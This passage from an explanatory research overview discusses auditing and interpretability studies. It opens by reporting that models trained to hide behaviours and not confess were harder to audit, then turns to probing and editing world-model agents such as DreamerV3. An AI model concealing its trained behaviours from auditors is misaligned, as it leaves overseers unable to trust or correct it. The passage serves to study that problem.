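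The results also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations, and the better a model was trained not to confess, the harder it was to audit. A method that works on one kind of model may therefore fail on another. Many of the trained behaviours are also tendencies rather than goals, so finding them does not show what, if anything, the model is trying to achieve.

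### The missing test on world-model agents

An agent with an explicit world model, such as DreamerV3, would be a particularly good subject for both methods. DreamerV3 learns by practising inside its world model, so researchers can examine what it expects to happen as well as what it does. But nobody appears to have published a study that changes such an agent's environment, edits its latent state to match, and compares its choices in the two cases. Several studies from 2026 cover parts of such a comparison.

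Three of them examine the world model's predictions:

- Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, found that two world models trained on Atari games contain readable information about the positions of objects and the score. Shifting the corresponding activations changed what the models predicted.
- Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, edited three world models, including DreamerV3's, and checked whether the effect lasted. When they copied in the activations that the real observation would have produced, later predictions improved in all nine combinations of model and task. For DreamerV3 in the game Crafter, accuracy rose by 2.7 points at once and by an average of 1.2 points over the next eight steps.
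- Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, carried out the same actions in a real environment and in a world model's imagination. For a simulated running robot, three versions of one world model contained readable information about the robot's current state. But their predictions of how an action would affect its speed five steps later were worse than assuming no effect at all. A different world model did not fail this badly.

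The result from Vakalis matters for anyone who uses probes to learn what an agent believes. A probe can show that an agent knows where things are even when the agent is wrong about what its actions will do. To explain a choice, researchers need to check both kinds of belief.

None of these studies shows how an edit affects an agent's choices. Yao and colleagues, for example, fixed the actions in advance so that they could compare edited and unedited predictions. To find out, researchers could move an object in front of a DreamerV3 agent, then replay the episode with the object in its old place and the agent's memory edited to put it in the new place. If the agent acted differently in the two versions, the world model's predictions could help show whether the edit had failed to change what the agent expected or whether the agent had acted on something else.
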